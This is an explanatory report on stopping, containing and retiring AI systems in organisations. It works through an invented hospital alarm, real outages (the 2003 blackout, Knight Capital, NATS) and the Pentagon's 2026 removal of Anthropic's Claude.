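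Nobody knows how much harm the errors did, because officers and judges also weighed other information and the inspectorate didn't examine how often they followed a wrong score.

### Why people stop too late

The probation service apparently didn't know about the fault until the inspectorate looked. People also keep systems running after they begin to suspect a fault, partly because of the money and effort already spent. A hospital that paid two million euros for its alarm can't recover the money by keeping the alarm on, so the price shouldn't affect the decision to switch it off. But the manager who argued for the purchase may feel that switching it off would prove her wrong, and ask for another week of data.

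Authority can also be unclear. A night nurse may think that informatics staff must decide because the fault is technical. The informatics staff may think that a doctor must decide because patients are at risk, and the doctor may assume that the supplier is already dealing with it. The system can then still be running in the morning even though all three are worried. Naming one person and a deputy prevents this only if both know they have been named, so the hospital should practise shutting the system down on a night shift.

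Fear of blame makes people wait too long to switch a system off. If the senior nurse switches off a sound system and a patient dies, she will be blamed alone, whereas the supplier, the hospital and other staff would share the blame if she left a faulty one running. Suppose she therefore counts a mistaken stop as 10 units a day instead of its real weight of 2. Even with a rehearsed fallback, she will wait until the chance of a fault is about 36%, although 10% would be enough to justify stopping. The hospital can promise not to punish anyone for a stop that followed the criterion. It can also require a written, signed reason for leaving the system on after the limit has been passed, so that someone is responsible for that decision too.

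Differences in rank make it harder to decide to switch a system off. Müller and colleagues warn that integrators may not speak up to powerful users, either at the start or later, during use and maintenance. Suppose an integrator finds that the software behind the government committee's one-page summary has started inventing quotations. The minister likes the summaries, wants the next one in an hour and can end the integrator's contract, so she may keep quiet about the fault.

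Müller and colleagues cite the US Congress's purchase of Abrams tanks that the Army didn't want as an example of political will defeating expert advice. The case shows that politicians can overrule specialists, but it involved no AI and the Army wasn't silent. Müller and colleagues don't count how often integrators have kept quiet about a fault. Such a count would be hard to make because people who say nothing leave few records.

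They add that integrators have some bargaining power, because nobody can introduce the system without them. That power is probably greatest before launch. Once the system is running, users may need the integrator much less, just when she might have to ask them to stop using it. Before launch, she should therefore get written authority to stop the system.

The article's remedies include treating integrators as holders of complex, safety-critical posts rather than as junior technicians, giving them contracts to match, and holding regular discussions between them and users for as long as the system runs. For the committee, the contract could let the integrator herself withdraw any summary containing a quotation that isn't in the original message. She could report this to an office outside the minister's control, which would also decide whether to renew her contract. The minister could still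 ask analysts for their own summary, but he couldn't order her to restore the faulty one.

### Should the system switch itself off?

An automatic stop isn't afraid of the minister and doesn't sleep at night. The drawback is that it will sometimes stop a sound system. Suppose the hospital has two serious faults a year, and an automatic stop reacts ten hours sooner than staff would. At 18 units a day, it prevents

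2 × 18 × 10/24 = 15 units of harm a year.

If it also stops a sound system nine times a year, for a day each time, the false stops cost

9 × (2 + 10) = 108 units.

In this case the automatic stop does more harm than good. But if nurses have rehearsed the fallback, so that switching to it causes no loss, and staff can recognise and reverse a false stop within two hours, the nine false stops cause a total loss of only 1.5 units. The automatic stop is then worth having, so its value depends as much on how well staff are prepared as on its accuracy.

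After repeated false stops, somebody may disable the mechanism or raise its limit until it never acts, a risk that is hard to calculate. Automatic stops also tend to act in unusual conditions, which may be when people need the system most. After a train crash, for example, a surge of alarms may be correct but still trigger the stop. In war, an enemy who learns the limit could feed the system strange data to switch it off just before an attack.

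A middle course is to let the software stop the system unless a person objects. At the twelfth alarm, the senior nurse gets a message with the bedside findings. She has an hour to keep the system on, and must give a reason if she does. If she doesn't respond, whether because she is busy, asleep or afraid to decide, the wards switch to the paper score. This suits a hospital with a rehearsed fallback, where an unnecessary stop does little harm. Where a sudden stop is dangerous, the software should contact a second person before stopping the system.

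## How do failures spread, and how can a system be stopped without causing more?

Stopping a system suddenly is dangerous when other people or systems rely on it. Suppose the bed managers in the invented hospital have a spreadsheet that reads every patient's risk score each morning and estimates how many intensive care beds the hospital will need. They never told the informatics staff about it. One night a fault forces those staff to stop the deterioration alarm completely, so it produces no new scores. The spreadsheet counts each missing score as zero, so the managers plan for an almost empty intensive care unit.

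### How a fault reaches other systems

Everyone in this example did their job, and the spreadsheet calculated correctly from its inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby note that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions between parts that each work as required. People miss these interactions when they draw the system's boundary too narrowly, for example by ending the hazard analysis at the nurse's phone and leaving out the bed managers.

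Faults also spread through shared data. The change in glucose units that causes errors in the deterioration alarm would also cause errors in a tool that recommends insulin doses and another that plans patients' meals. A doctor who doubts one of these tools can't check it against the others, because all three use the same wrong number.

Several tools may also share a model. The hospital might use one supplier's language model to summarise notes, draft letters and sort messages from patients. Staff see three products, but an outage would stop all of them at once, and a faulty update could put the same mistake into each. (Relying on one supplier is also a problem if it withdraws the model.)

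Overloaded staff can spread a failure between systems that have no electronic connection. The responding nurse has two hours to spare each shift. If her share of the paper rounds that replace the alarm takes 90 minutes and checking insulin doses by hand takes 60, she can cover for either system alone. If both are off, she has 150 minutes of work to do in 120 and will be late for patients whom neither fault affected.

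CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, describes a similar risk in industry in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, for example in a dam or a water treatment plant. The agencies warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators, lead them into further errors and cause unnecessary shutdowns.

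### Drawing a dependency map

A dependency map shows what each part of the decision chain needs and who would notice if it stopped. Part of the hospital's map might look like this:

| Part | What it relies on | Who or what relies on it | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record | Power, hospital network | Alarm, insulin tool, printed list of patients | The alarm and the insulin tool stop too |
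| Deterioration alarm | Patient record, laboratory, phones | Nurses, bed managers' spreadsheet | Nurses use the paper score; the spreadsheet reads zeros |
| Phones | Wireless network | Alarm, nurses who need a doctor | Alarms don't arrive, and nurses can't call for help |
| Paper score | Printed list, nurses' time | Nurses | Nurses have only their own judgement |

A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops both the system and its fallback. To find these, the integrator crosses out one part at a time and traces the effects. In this hospital, the patient record is a single point of failure because the alarm's data and the patient list for the paper rounds come from the same computer. Printing the list every six hours would largely solve this. The integrator should check people this way too, since there may be only one technician who knows how to restart the alarm.

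The hardest part is finding users whom nobody listed. Access logs show which accounts have read the scores, and should cover at least a year because some reports run only once a quarter. The integrator can also announce a ten-minute test at a quiet time, hide the scores and see who phones to ask about them. For every user on the map, she then asks what happens if the score is missing, late or wrong. The bed managers' spreadsheet, for example, should show a missing score as "unknown", so that a person has to deal with it.

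Three official investigations document how such failures spread. The systems involved all followed rules that programmers had written, so these cases are not evidence of how often learned models fail. But learned models rely on the same kinds of data links, backups and staff.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, lost the software that warned its control room of trouble on the grid. According to BTW Media, the alarms failed at about 14:14, when the grid was still within its operating limits. At 15:05, one of the company's large transmission lines touched a tree and shut down.

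When a line shuts down, its current moves to other lines. Those lines heat up and sag, so they are more likely to touch a tree or overload. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) records that FirstEnergy had lost three large lines before 16:00, and that smaller ones began to fail at 15:39. Another large line shut down at 16:05:57. Less than five minutes later, the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid.

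The blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Some Americans had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

FirstEnergy initially said it had missed the line failures because its alarm system wasn't working. But Shepard (2003), in *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout*, also reported that the regional grid coordinator had spoken to the company at least three times while the trouble was growing. NERC, the body responsible for the grid's reliability standards, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). It blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, including those who should have kept trees away from the lines.

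The task force's investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its network around Cleveland, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Cutting off some of its own customers to protect everyone else would have been hard to justify, because the company didn't know how bad things were. Regular test alarms, like those in the hospital, could have shown its operators that the alarm software had stopped.

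### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, used software called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers, but a technician missed the eighth. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, which regulates American stock markets, says Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

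The eighth server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the counter that stopped this function once it had filled a customer's order, without retesting the function. The new code reused a marker that had once switched the function on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with this marker reached the eighth server, which kept sending out trades for orders it had already filled.

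In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Between about 8:01 and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system had sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails with an error message that named the old function. These could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

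The staff then looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders with the marker kept arriving, so those servers also began to run the old function, and the losses grew. Rollback is usually a sensible repair, but Knight's staff restored the old code without stopping the marked orders.

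Simply comparing the orders entering SMARS with those leaving it could have revealed the fault, and an automatic limit could have stopped it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block any trades. If the positions had grown at an even rate, they would have passed that limit in about a second, faster than any person could react. People could still have ended the trading well before 45 minutes, but Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying these findings.

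### One flight plan stops the British system

On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, an airline's flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris stopped the software that prepares flight plans for British air traffic controllers. An independent panel investigated for the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, and the resulting *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) explains the fault in detail.

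The software has to find where each flight enters and leaves British airspace. For this flight, it identified the exit point as DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But DVL in the airline's original plan meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft seemed to leave British airspace long before entering it. The software stopped itself so that controllers wouldn't receive corrupt data. The backup took over, ran the same program on the same plan, and stopped as well. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

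| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Both systems stop, and staff begin entering plans by hand |
| 10:12 | NATS, which runs the service, agrees that its on-call engineer should come in |
| 11:00 | Restrictions begin, at 360 flights an hour |
| 11:47 | The engineer arrives |
| 12:32 | The four-hour store of processed plans runs out |
| 12:39 | NATS engineers speak to the manufacturer |
| 13:00 | NATS cuts the limit to 30 flights an hour |
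| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | The last restrictions end |

Staff could process about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software processed 700 to 800 at a busy time. Nobody reported a safety incident caused by the failure, but more than 700,000 passengers had a delayed or cancelled flight, and the last rerouted journeys were not completed until the following weekend. The panel puts the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

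The repair took so long partly because the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue in another system. Each time engineers restarted the software and reconnected it, the same plan arrived and stopped it again. The manufacturer's engineers found the solution within about half an hour of being asked, because they understood how the two systems interacted. NATS's own experts knew each system well but not the connection between them. NATS had written that its systems changed too often for anyone to keep a complete map up to date, and called this a minor finding, but the panel considered it major.

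Setting the faulty plan aside and carrying on with the others would have contained the failure. NATS argued this was impractical because the software couldn't tell whether one plan or many were affected. The panel disagreed, and later tests supported the panel. In June 2024 NATS discovered that the original 2018 version would have sent this plan to a person and kept running. The manufacturer had left out the necessary check when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS hadn't known the check existed. NATS could also have addressed its concern with a limit, for example by having the software set aside single plans but stop if five failed within an hour.

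### Containing a fault

Isolation means being able to cut one connection and keep the rest. In the hospital, the bed managers' spreadsheet should read a separate copy of the scores, so that a fault in the spreadsheet can't slow down the alarm.

Limits on rate and volume give people time to react. If an insulin tool normally recommends about 20 dose changes an hour across the hospital, a limit of 40 an hour would hold any further recommendations until a pharmacist had looked at them. Like an automatic stop, the limit could also take effect during a real emergency, so someone must be available to raise it.

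In software, a circuit breaker is a rule that stops one system from calling another after repeated failures. After three failed attempts, it might block all requests for a minute, then let one through as a test. If that request succeeds, normal traffic resumes. If the same request keeps causing the failure, the breaker should set it aside, which would have ended the repeated crashes at NATS. But automatic protection can also spread the problem. When a power line disconnects to prevent overheating, its current shifts to neighbouring lines, so engineers have to test protective devices together.

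A fallback has to be independent of the system it replaces. Suppose a computer and its backup each fail on one day in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If one in ten of each computer's failures comes from a shared fault, such as an error in a program they both run, both will fail on the same day about once in 900 days. NATS's backup had its own room, power supply and data feed, which protected it against fire or a broken cable but not against the flight plan.

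Using different software for the backup and keeping enough people to do the work manually are both expensive. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to reach 80% of the software's capacity by hand. This would pay for itself only if it prevented a loss as large as that of August 2023 every seven to nine years. NATS also expected so much manual entry to introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted that the full scheme wasn't justified, but it asked NATS to look for smaller improvements and to match the engineers on site to traffic levels.

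### When "off" is not the safe state

A system's safe state is the condition in which it does the least harm after a fault. A train is usually safest standing still, and Bloomfield and Rushby's example of a safe failure is a train that halts when it fails. An aircraft in flight can't stop. When the British software stopped, controllers could delay departures from Europe, but they still had to guide aircraft that were already in the air or coming from further away.

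Some models help keep equipment safe, so switching them off removes a protection. CISA mentions small models in industrial controllers that detect anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a known safe state. A simpler control has to take over before anyone stops such a model.

A safe state may also stay safe for only a limited time. Suppose software that recommends a power station's output fails. Operators can keep to the last recommendation for ten minutes, but by evening demand will have changed and the same setting could overload a line. NATS had four hours of processed plans stored, but they became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route. The specification should define the safe state and how long it stays safe.

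The dependency map determines the order of shutdown. When there is time, the fallback should start before the system stops. In the hospital, nurses first begin the paper rounds, then the bed managers stop using the scores, and finally informatics staff hide the alarms and shut down the model. If a system does harm as quickly as Knight's did, staff should cut its connection to the outside world before starting the fallback, and look for the cause afterwards.

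Staff restart the system in the reverse of the order in which they shut it down. They reconnect the data, check that the readings are current and set aside any messages that arrived during the fault, because nurses may otherwise get alarms about patients whom a doctor treated hours ago. Then they run the model without showing its scores to anyone, return the scores to the bed managers and switch on the alarm one ward at a time. Each ward continues its paper rounds until a test alarm has reached its phone.

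### The queue after the repair

Work that arrives during a shutdown doesn't disappear. Suppose a regional centre receives 120 X-rays an hour. With an AI system that marks suspicious areas, its doctors can read 140 an hour, but without it they manage only 80. If the system is off for three hours, the number of X-rays left waiting is

(120 − 80) × 3 = 120

When the system returns, the doctors can read 20 more X-rays an hour than arrive, so clearing the queue takes

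120 / (140 − 120) = 6 hours

A three-hour stop therefore puts the centre behind for nine hours. Two-thirds of the waiting happens after the repair, when managers may already have announced that the problem is over. Airlines complained of a similar problem with NATS, which ended its conference calls when the restrictions were being lifted, although aircraft and crews were still in the wrong places.

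Spare capacity matters more than a slightly faster repair. If the doctors could read only 125 X-rays an hour with the system, the same queue would take 24 hours to clear. If the centre instead brought in colleagues who read another 40 an hour, it would take two hours. The centre can also reduce arrivals by asking hospitals to postpone routine X-rays, much as NATS limited departures. Meanwhile, someone has to decide which patients go first, since reading strictly in order of arrival would leave an urgent X-ray behind dozens of routine ones.

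### What people forget

These sums assume that doctors can still read 80 X-rays an hour by themselves. If they are out of practice and manage only 60, three hours without the system leaves 180 X-rays waiting, and clearing the backlog takes nine hours. They may also miss more abnormalities. CISA warns that operators who depend on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment safely by hand.

There is some evidence of this in medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

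The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study compared different patients at different times, without randomisation, so other changes at the centres could account for part of the fall. It also covered only 19 doctors, all experienced, and can't show whether their results would have recovered with practice. The finding is a reason to measure unaided performance, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much skill other professions will lose.

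Real shutdowns are too rare to keep people in practice. If the X-ray system fails once every two years and a doctor is on duty a fifth of the time, she will work through a failure about once in ten years. The centre could rotate its doctors so that a tenth of them are always reading without the system. Its capacity would fall from 140 to 134 X-rays an hour, still above the 120 that arrive. Clearing a queue of 120 would take more than eight hours instead of six, and patients whose X-rays are read without the system would lose whatever benefit it brings.

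Organisations can also lose knowledge when people retire. The panel reported that by 2030 NATS will have almost nobody left with the expertise to maintain its current flight planning systems. The replacement was due in the 2000s and is now planned for 2030.

### What drills must practise

A drill should test the fallback at full load. Entering five flight plans by hand shows that staff know the procedure, but it doesn't show what happens when 800 arrive in an hour. The X-ray centre could use old X-rays to create a realistic queue, and record how many its doctors read and how many findings they miss.

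Some drills should take place at night or on a public holiday, without the person who knows the system best. At NATS the on-call engineer was at home, couldn't do the full restart remotely, and took about an hour and a half to reach the site. Nobody asked the manufacturer for help until four hours after the failure. A drill would probably have exposed both delays. Drills should also include a real call to the supplier and a check that every password works.

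Other organisations also have to take part. Some British airports first learned of the failure from the news, and the telephone conference system couldn't cope with everyone who needed it. The panel recommended regular rehearsals for the whole aviation sector. A report on an earlier NATS failure, in December 2014, had criticised the lack of joint planning.

In at least one drill, the organiser should stop the alarms without announcing it on the screen and measure how long it takes anyone to notice, while a second team watches the patients or the power lines. Another drill should start with two systems off at once, because both fallback plans may rely on the same nurse or technician.

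Staff must also practise returning to normal operation, including handling the queue and the old messages. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the test data to set prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Test data should therefore carry a label that makes live systems reject it, and somebody should check that none of it is left before work resumes.

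## What happens when a model has to be replaced or withdrawn for good?

Retirement is the planned and permanent removal of a system or of a model inside it. After a temporary shutdown, nurses get back the alarm they know, but if the hospital replaces the model or the supplier stops offering it, they get a different alarm or none. Retirement can happen when a supplier closes down or drops an old product, when a customer falls out with a supplier, or when a government forbids a product's use.

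Replacing a model is a new integration, even if the screen looks the same afterwards, because people have adapted everything else to the old model. Integrators chose the threshold to suit its scores and wrote prompts (instructions to a language model) that worked with it. Testers looked for its known faults, and users learned when to doubt it. Connecting the new model may be the quick part. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*).

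### Just as accurate, but worse at first

Suppose the invented hospital's old and new models each catch 400 of the 500 patients who deteriorate in a year. The old model mostly misses young patients, whose blood pressure often stays normal until late. Nurses have learned this, so they watch young patients closely and find 60 of the 100 patients the model misses. The new model mostly misses older patients whose heart medicines keep their pulse slow. The nurses don't know this yet, so they find only 30 of the 100 it misses. At that rate the hospital would find 430 deteriorating patients a year instead of 460, even though both models catch the same number.

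Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, expects something similar when soldiers and analysts change models. She told Scientific American that she worries about a slightly higher risk of automation bias early on, because people will be looking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. According to the article, the most experienced users are most at risk because they have built the most around the old model. This is a prediction, and nobody seems to have measured the effect.

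Prompts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the government committee's old model tended to leave out evidence against its conclusion, so an analyst wrote a prompt that repeated the instruction to include such evidence three times. A new model that follows instructions more literally might fill half the page with weak objections.

### The steps, and how long they take

For the deterioration alarm, a replacement might go like this. The durations are invented.

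| Step | What the hospital does | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of uses | Lists every ward, report and program that uses the scores | 3 |
| Candidate models | Compares suppliers against the specification and negotiates a contract | 6 |
| Repeat validation | Runs the candidates on frozen records and sets a new threshold | 3 |
| Parallel running | Runs the new model unseen beside the old one | 13 |
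| Switch | Trains nurses on the new model's errors and changes over ward by ward | 6 |
| Removal of access | Closes the old model's account and removes its code and data links | 1 |
| Retention of records | Stores the old configuration, scores and test results | Alongside the rest |

This adds up to 32 weeks if nothing fails. The hospital can save a few weeks by starting the inventory while it negotiates, but it can't shorten the parallel run much without losing evidence.

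The options should include having no model. Suppose new bedside monitors now help nurses find 440 of the 500 patients, and the alarm adds only ten more. If a missed case counts as much as nine false alarms, finding those ten patients justifies only 90 false alarms a year, but the alarm still causes 950. In that case, the hospital should retire the alarm without replacing it.

In the parallel run, both models score the same patients, so the doctor can concentrate on the cases where they disagree. Suppose 125 patients deteriorate in three months. Both models catch 97 and both miss 12. The new model alone catches 13, and the old one alone catches 3. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split this favourable to the new model only about once in a hundred times. Someone should still read the records of the three patients only the old model caught, because they may have something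 in common.

This comparison can make the new model look better than it is, because nurses act on the old model's alarms but never see the new one's. Successful treatment can make a correct alarm from the old model look false, but it doesn't have this effect on alarms that only the new model raised. The hospital should therefore judge the old model's alarms by what nurses found at the bedside.

People often neglect to remove the old system because the new one already works without that step. Knight Capital's losses began with an old function that nobody had removed. Old versions also stay in use, as the first Epic Sepsis Model did in many hospitals after Epic released the second version.

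An organisation still needs records of a model after removing it from use. If a patient's family complains a year later, the hospital has to know which version scored the patient, what data it received and what the nurse saw. The hospital may not be allowed to keep a copy of a supplier's model, so it should at least store the version number, inputs and outputs with each decision.

### Why the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal

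In 2026, during a war, the US Defense Department had to replace Anthropic's language model Claude throughout the department. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the department in July 2025, and Claude was the first language model on the department's classified networks. According to Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026), one reason Claude was first is that it was the easiest to install on Amazon's cloud, which supplies most of the department's shared cloud computing.

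The two sides then disagreed about the terms of use. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases, and that the technology could not handle some uses safely and reliably. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the department argued that the uses that worried Anthropic were already prohibited.

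They also disagreed about who should set such limits. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the Pentagon said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Amodei replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, feared that the model might stop working during a mission.

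The extent of the restrictions is in dispute. In February Amodei said he insisted on only the two limits. In November Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Seven months instead of six

On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces how the deadline moved:

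| Date | What happened | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer gives 180 days | 2 September |
| 2 April | She issues a nearly identical memo with a new 180 days | 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | |
| 9 July | The Air Force's research laboratory formally notifies contractors | 1 September for them |

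By 9 July, 98 of the 180 days in the April memo had passed. The laboratory wanted contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August. Some had heard earlier, but those who first heard from this notice had 23 days to complete the inventory. Breaking Defense points out that software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program relies on Claude. The department didn't have a full picture of its own use either. In February, according to Defense One, it was reportedly still asking commands how much they used Anthropic.

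Maven, the military's platform for intelligence and targeting, was one of the hardest cases. Reuters reported on 4 March that many of its prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) were built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source said Palantir would have to replace Claude and rebuild parts of the software. Sources told Defense One that operators would also have to change the data they fed into the models, reconsider how they shared data with intelligence agencies that used Claude, and check that the replacements worked as expected.

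Before the ban, those sources had estimated the time needed at three months or more, possibly over a year. The head of a government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months, according to *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026), a Reuters report from 19 March.

The same report describes the effect on daily work. Some staff went back to searching large data sets by hand in programs such as Excel. Developers faced losing the AI agents they had built to sift data. Others were "slow-rolling" the change, because they were still building workflows with Claude or expected the two sides to settle. Officials and contractors had to decide whether to switch fully to another supplier or switch in a way that would let them return quickly.

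Sources told CBS News that the military was using Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's order. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the memo of 6 March allowed exemptions for critical missions with "no viable alternative". Units that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risks, and only the chief information officer could approve it.

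On 5 October the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". That was a little over seven months after the first order and six days after the last deadline. In November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon used Claude at all. He said it didn't use Claude for "war activities", for its supply chain or for the things Anthropic refuses to do. Unlike the October statement, his answer doesn't rule out other uses, though he may have been speaking loosely.

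### When did Claude leave Maven?

Accounts of the final months conflict. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved, and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several people, including former defence officials and contractors, told the BBC that in the week before the October statement the department was still using Claude for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Several of them described Claude as embedded in Maven.

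If 10% of the work was still to move on 10 September, people could well have been using Claude later that month. The accounts conflict only about Maven, and the BBC does not quote its sources on when Maven last used Claude. Palantir might have changed Maven's main model in the spring while some workflows kept calling the old one. Or the sources, some of whom had left the department, might have been describing an earlier arrangement. Michael also had a reason to present the move as nearly complete. Access logs would settle the question, and any organisation should check them before it announces that a model has been removed.

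It is even less clear whether the replacements work as well. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March a contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. These are opinions about different versions, and neither man gave test results. The speed of the change doesn't show that the earlier estimates were wrong, because the department may have shortened its checks.

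One official told Vincent that they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government platform, where users couldn't build agents or connect the model to their e-mail, so a better model might not have helped much.

### The court cases

The government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each declaration in a separate court. MeriTalk reports that a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, and that the appeals court in Washington upheld the other declaration two to one on 25 September. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude from its systems and from defence contracts.

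*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, criticises the appeal ruling and explains how the courts differed. The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI, while the appeals court found that it had acted because the contract talks failed. The appeals court also held that the law didn't require malice on Anthropic's part.

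On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests seldom succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to, because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The judges had not decided by 20 November.

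The uncertainty is expensive for contractors. While the ruling stands, they may have to identify where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop using them if the department tells them to. If Anthropic wins, a judge could order agencies and contractors to undo much of the removal. A contractor could then resume using the products fairly quickly if it has kept its old prompts, settings and test results, but would have to start again if it has deleted them.

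### Would a second supplier have helped?

Michael has called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. In February another official admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly, because competing companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). At the time, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available to the military only on unclassified systems. The department now plans to use several models, and Stone (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that military interest in smaller AI firms has surged.

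A second supplier helps most if the organisation has already tested and approved that supplier's model. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance each year of losing its supplier. If finding and testing a replacement takes 200 days, the hospital will be without the system for an average of 20 days a year. If a tested model is ready and switching to it takes 20 days, the average falls to two days a year.

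Using models from several suppliers requires more testing. Suppose an organisation has 40 workflows, tests each one whenever a model changes, and gets four new versions a year from each supplier. One model requires 160 tests a year, and three require 480. At half a day per test, that is 240 working days instead of 80. The organisation could reduce testing to 180 tests a year by using one main model and keeping a second ready for only the five most important workflows. The other 35 workflows would then stop if the main supplier withdrew, so each needs a fallback without AI.

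Using several suppliers protects an organisation only if no single event can remove them all. Three models on one cloud service would all be unavailable if that service failed. Suppliers may also have similar terms. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic and, according to Scientific American, soon added limits on surveillance much like those Anthropic had wanted. A customer that objects to a restriction should check whether the second supplier has the same one.

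### Keeping the model in-house

An organisation can instead run a model on its own computers, under a licence that lets it keep a copy. The supplier then can't switch the model off or suddenly change it. But the organisation has to pay for the computers and staff, and repair faults itself. The model also falls behind newer ones on the market.

Keeping a copy of the model on site protects a hospital from its supplier, but the hospital's own managers, a regulator or a court can still order the model withdrawn. In the Anthropic case, the customer's own leadership ordered Claude's removal. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government, once it was installed. The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

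### What to put in the contract

The notice period should be at least as long as the replacement takes. For the hospital that is 32 weeks, so 90 days' notice would run out around the start of the parallel run. The Pentagon needed more than seven months, even with far more money and authority than a hospital has. Few suppliers will promise to keep an old model running that long for free. The hospital can ask for a shorter period if it keeps a tested second model.

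No notice period covers every case. A supplier will probably insist on the right to suspend a model at once if it finds a dangerous fault or a government orders it to, and a bankrupt supplier can't honour the notice period. The hospital still needs its paper score for those cases, and enough nurses to use it for months, because a fallback that relies on overtime may work for a weekend but fail in the third week.

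Exit terms settle what each side must do when the contract ends. The hospital should be able to take its prompts, thresholds, test cases and stored scores in a format that other software can read. The supplier should help with the move at an agreed price, then delete its copies of patient data and confirm the deletion in writing. The contract should also require the supplier to name any other company's model inside its product. Otherwise, the hospital could buy from two suppliers and discover too late that both depend on the same third company.

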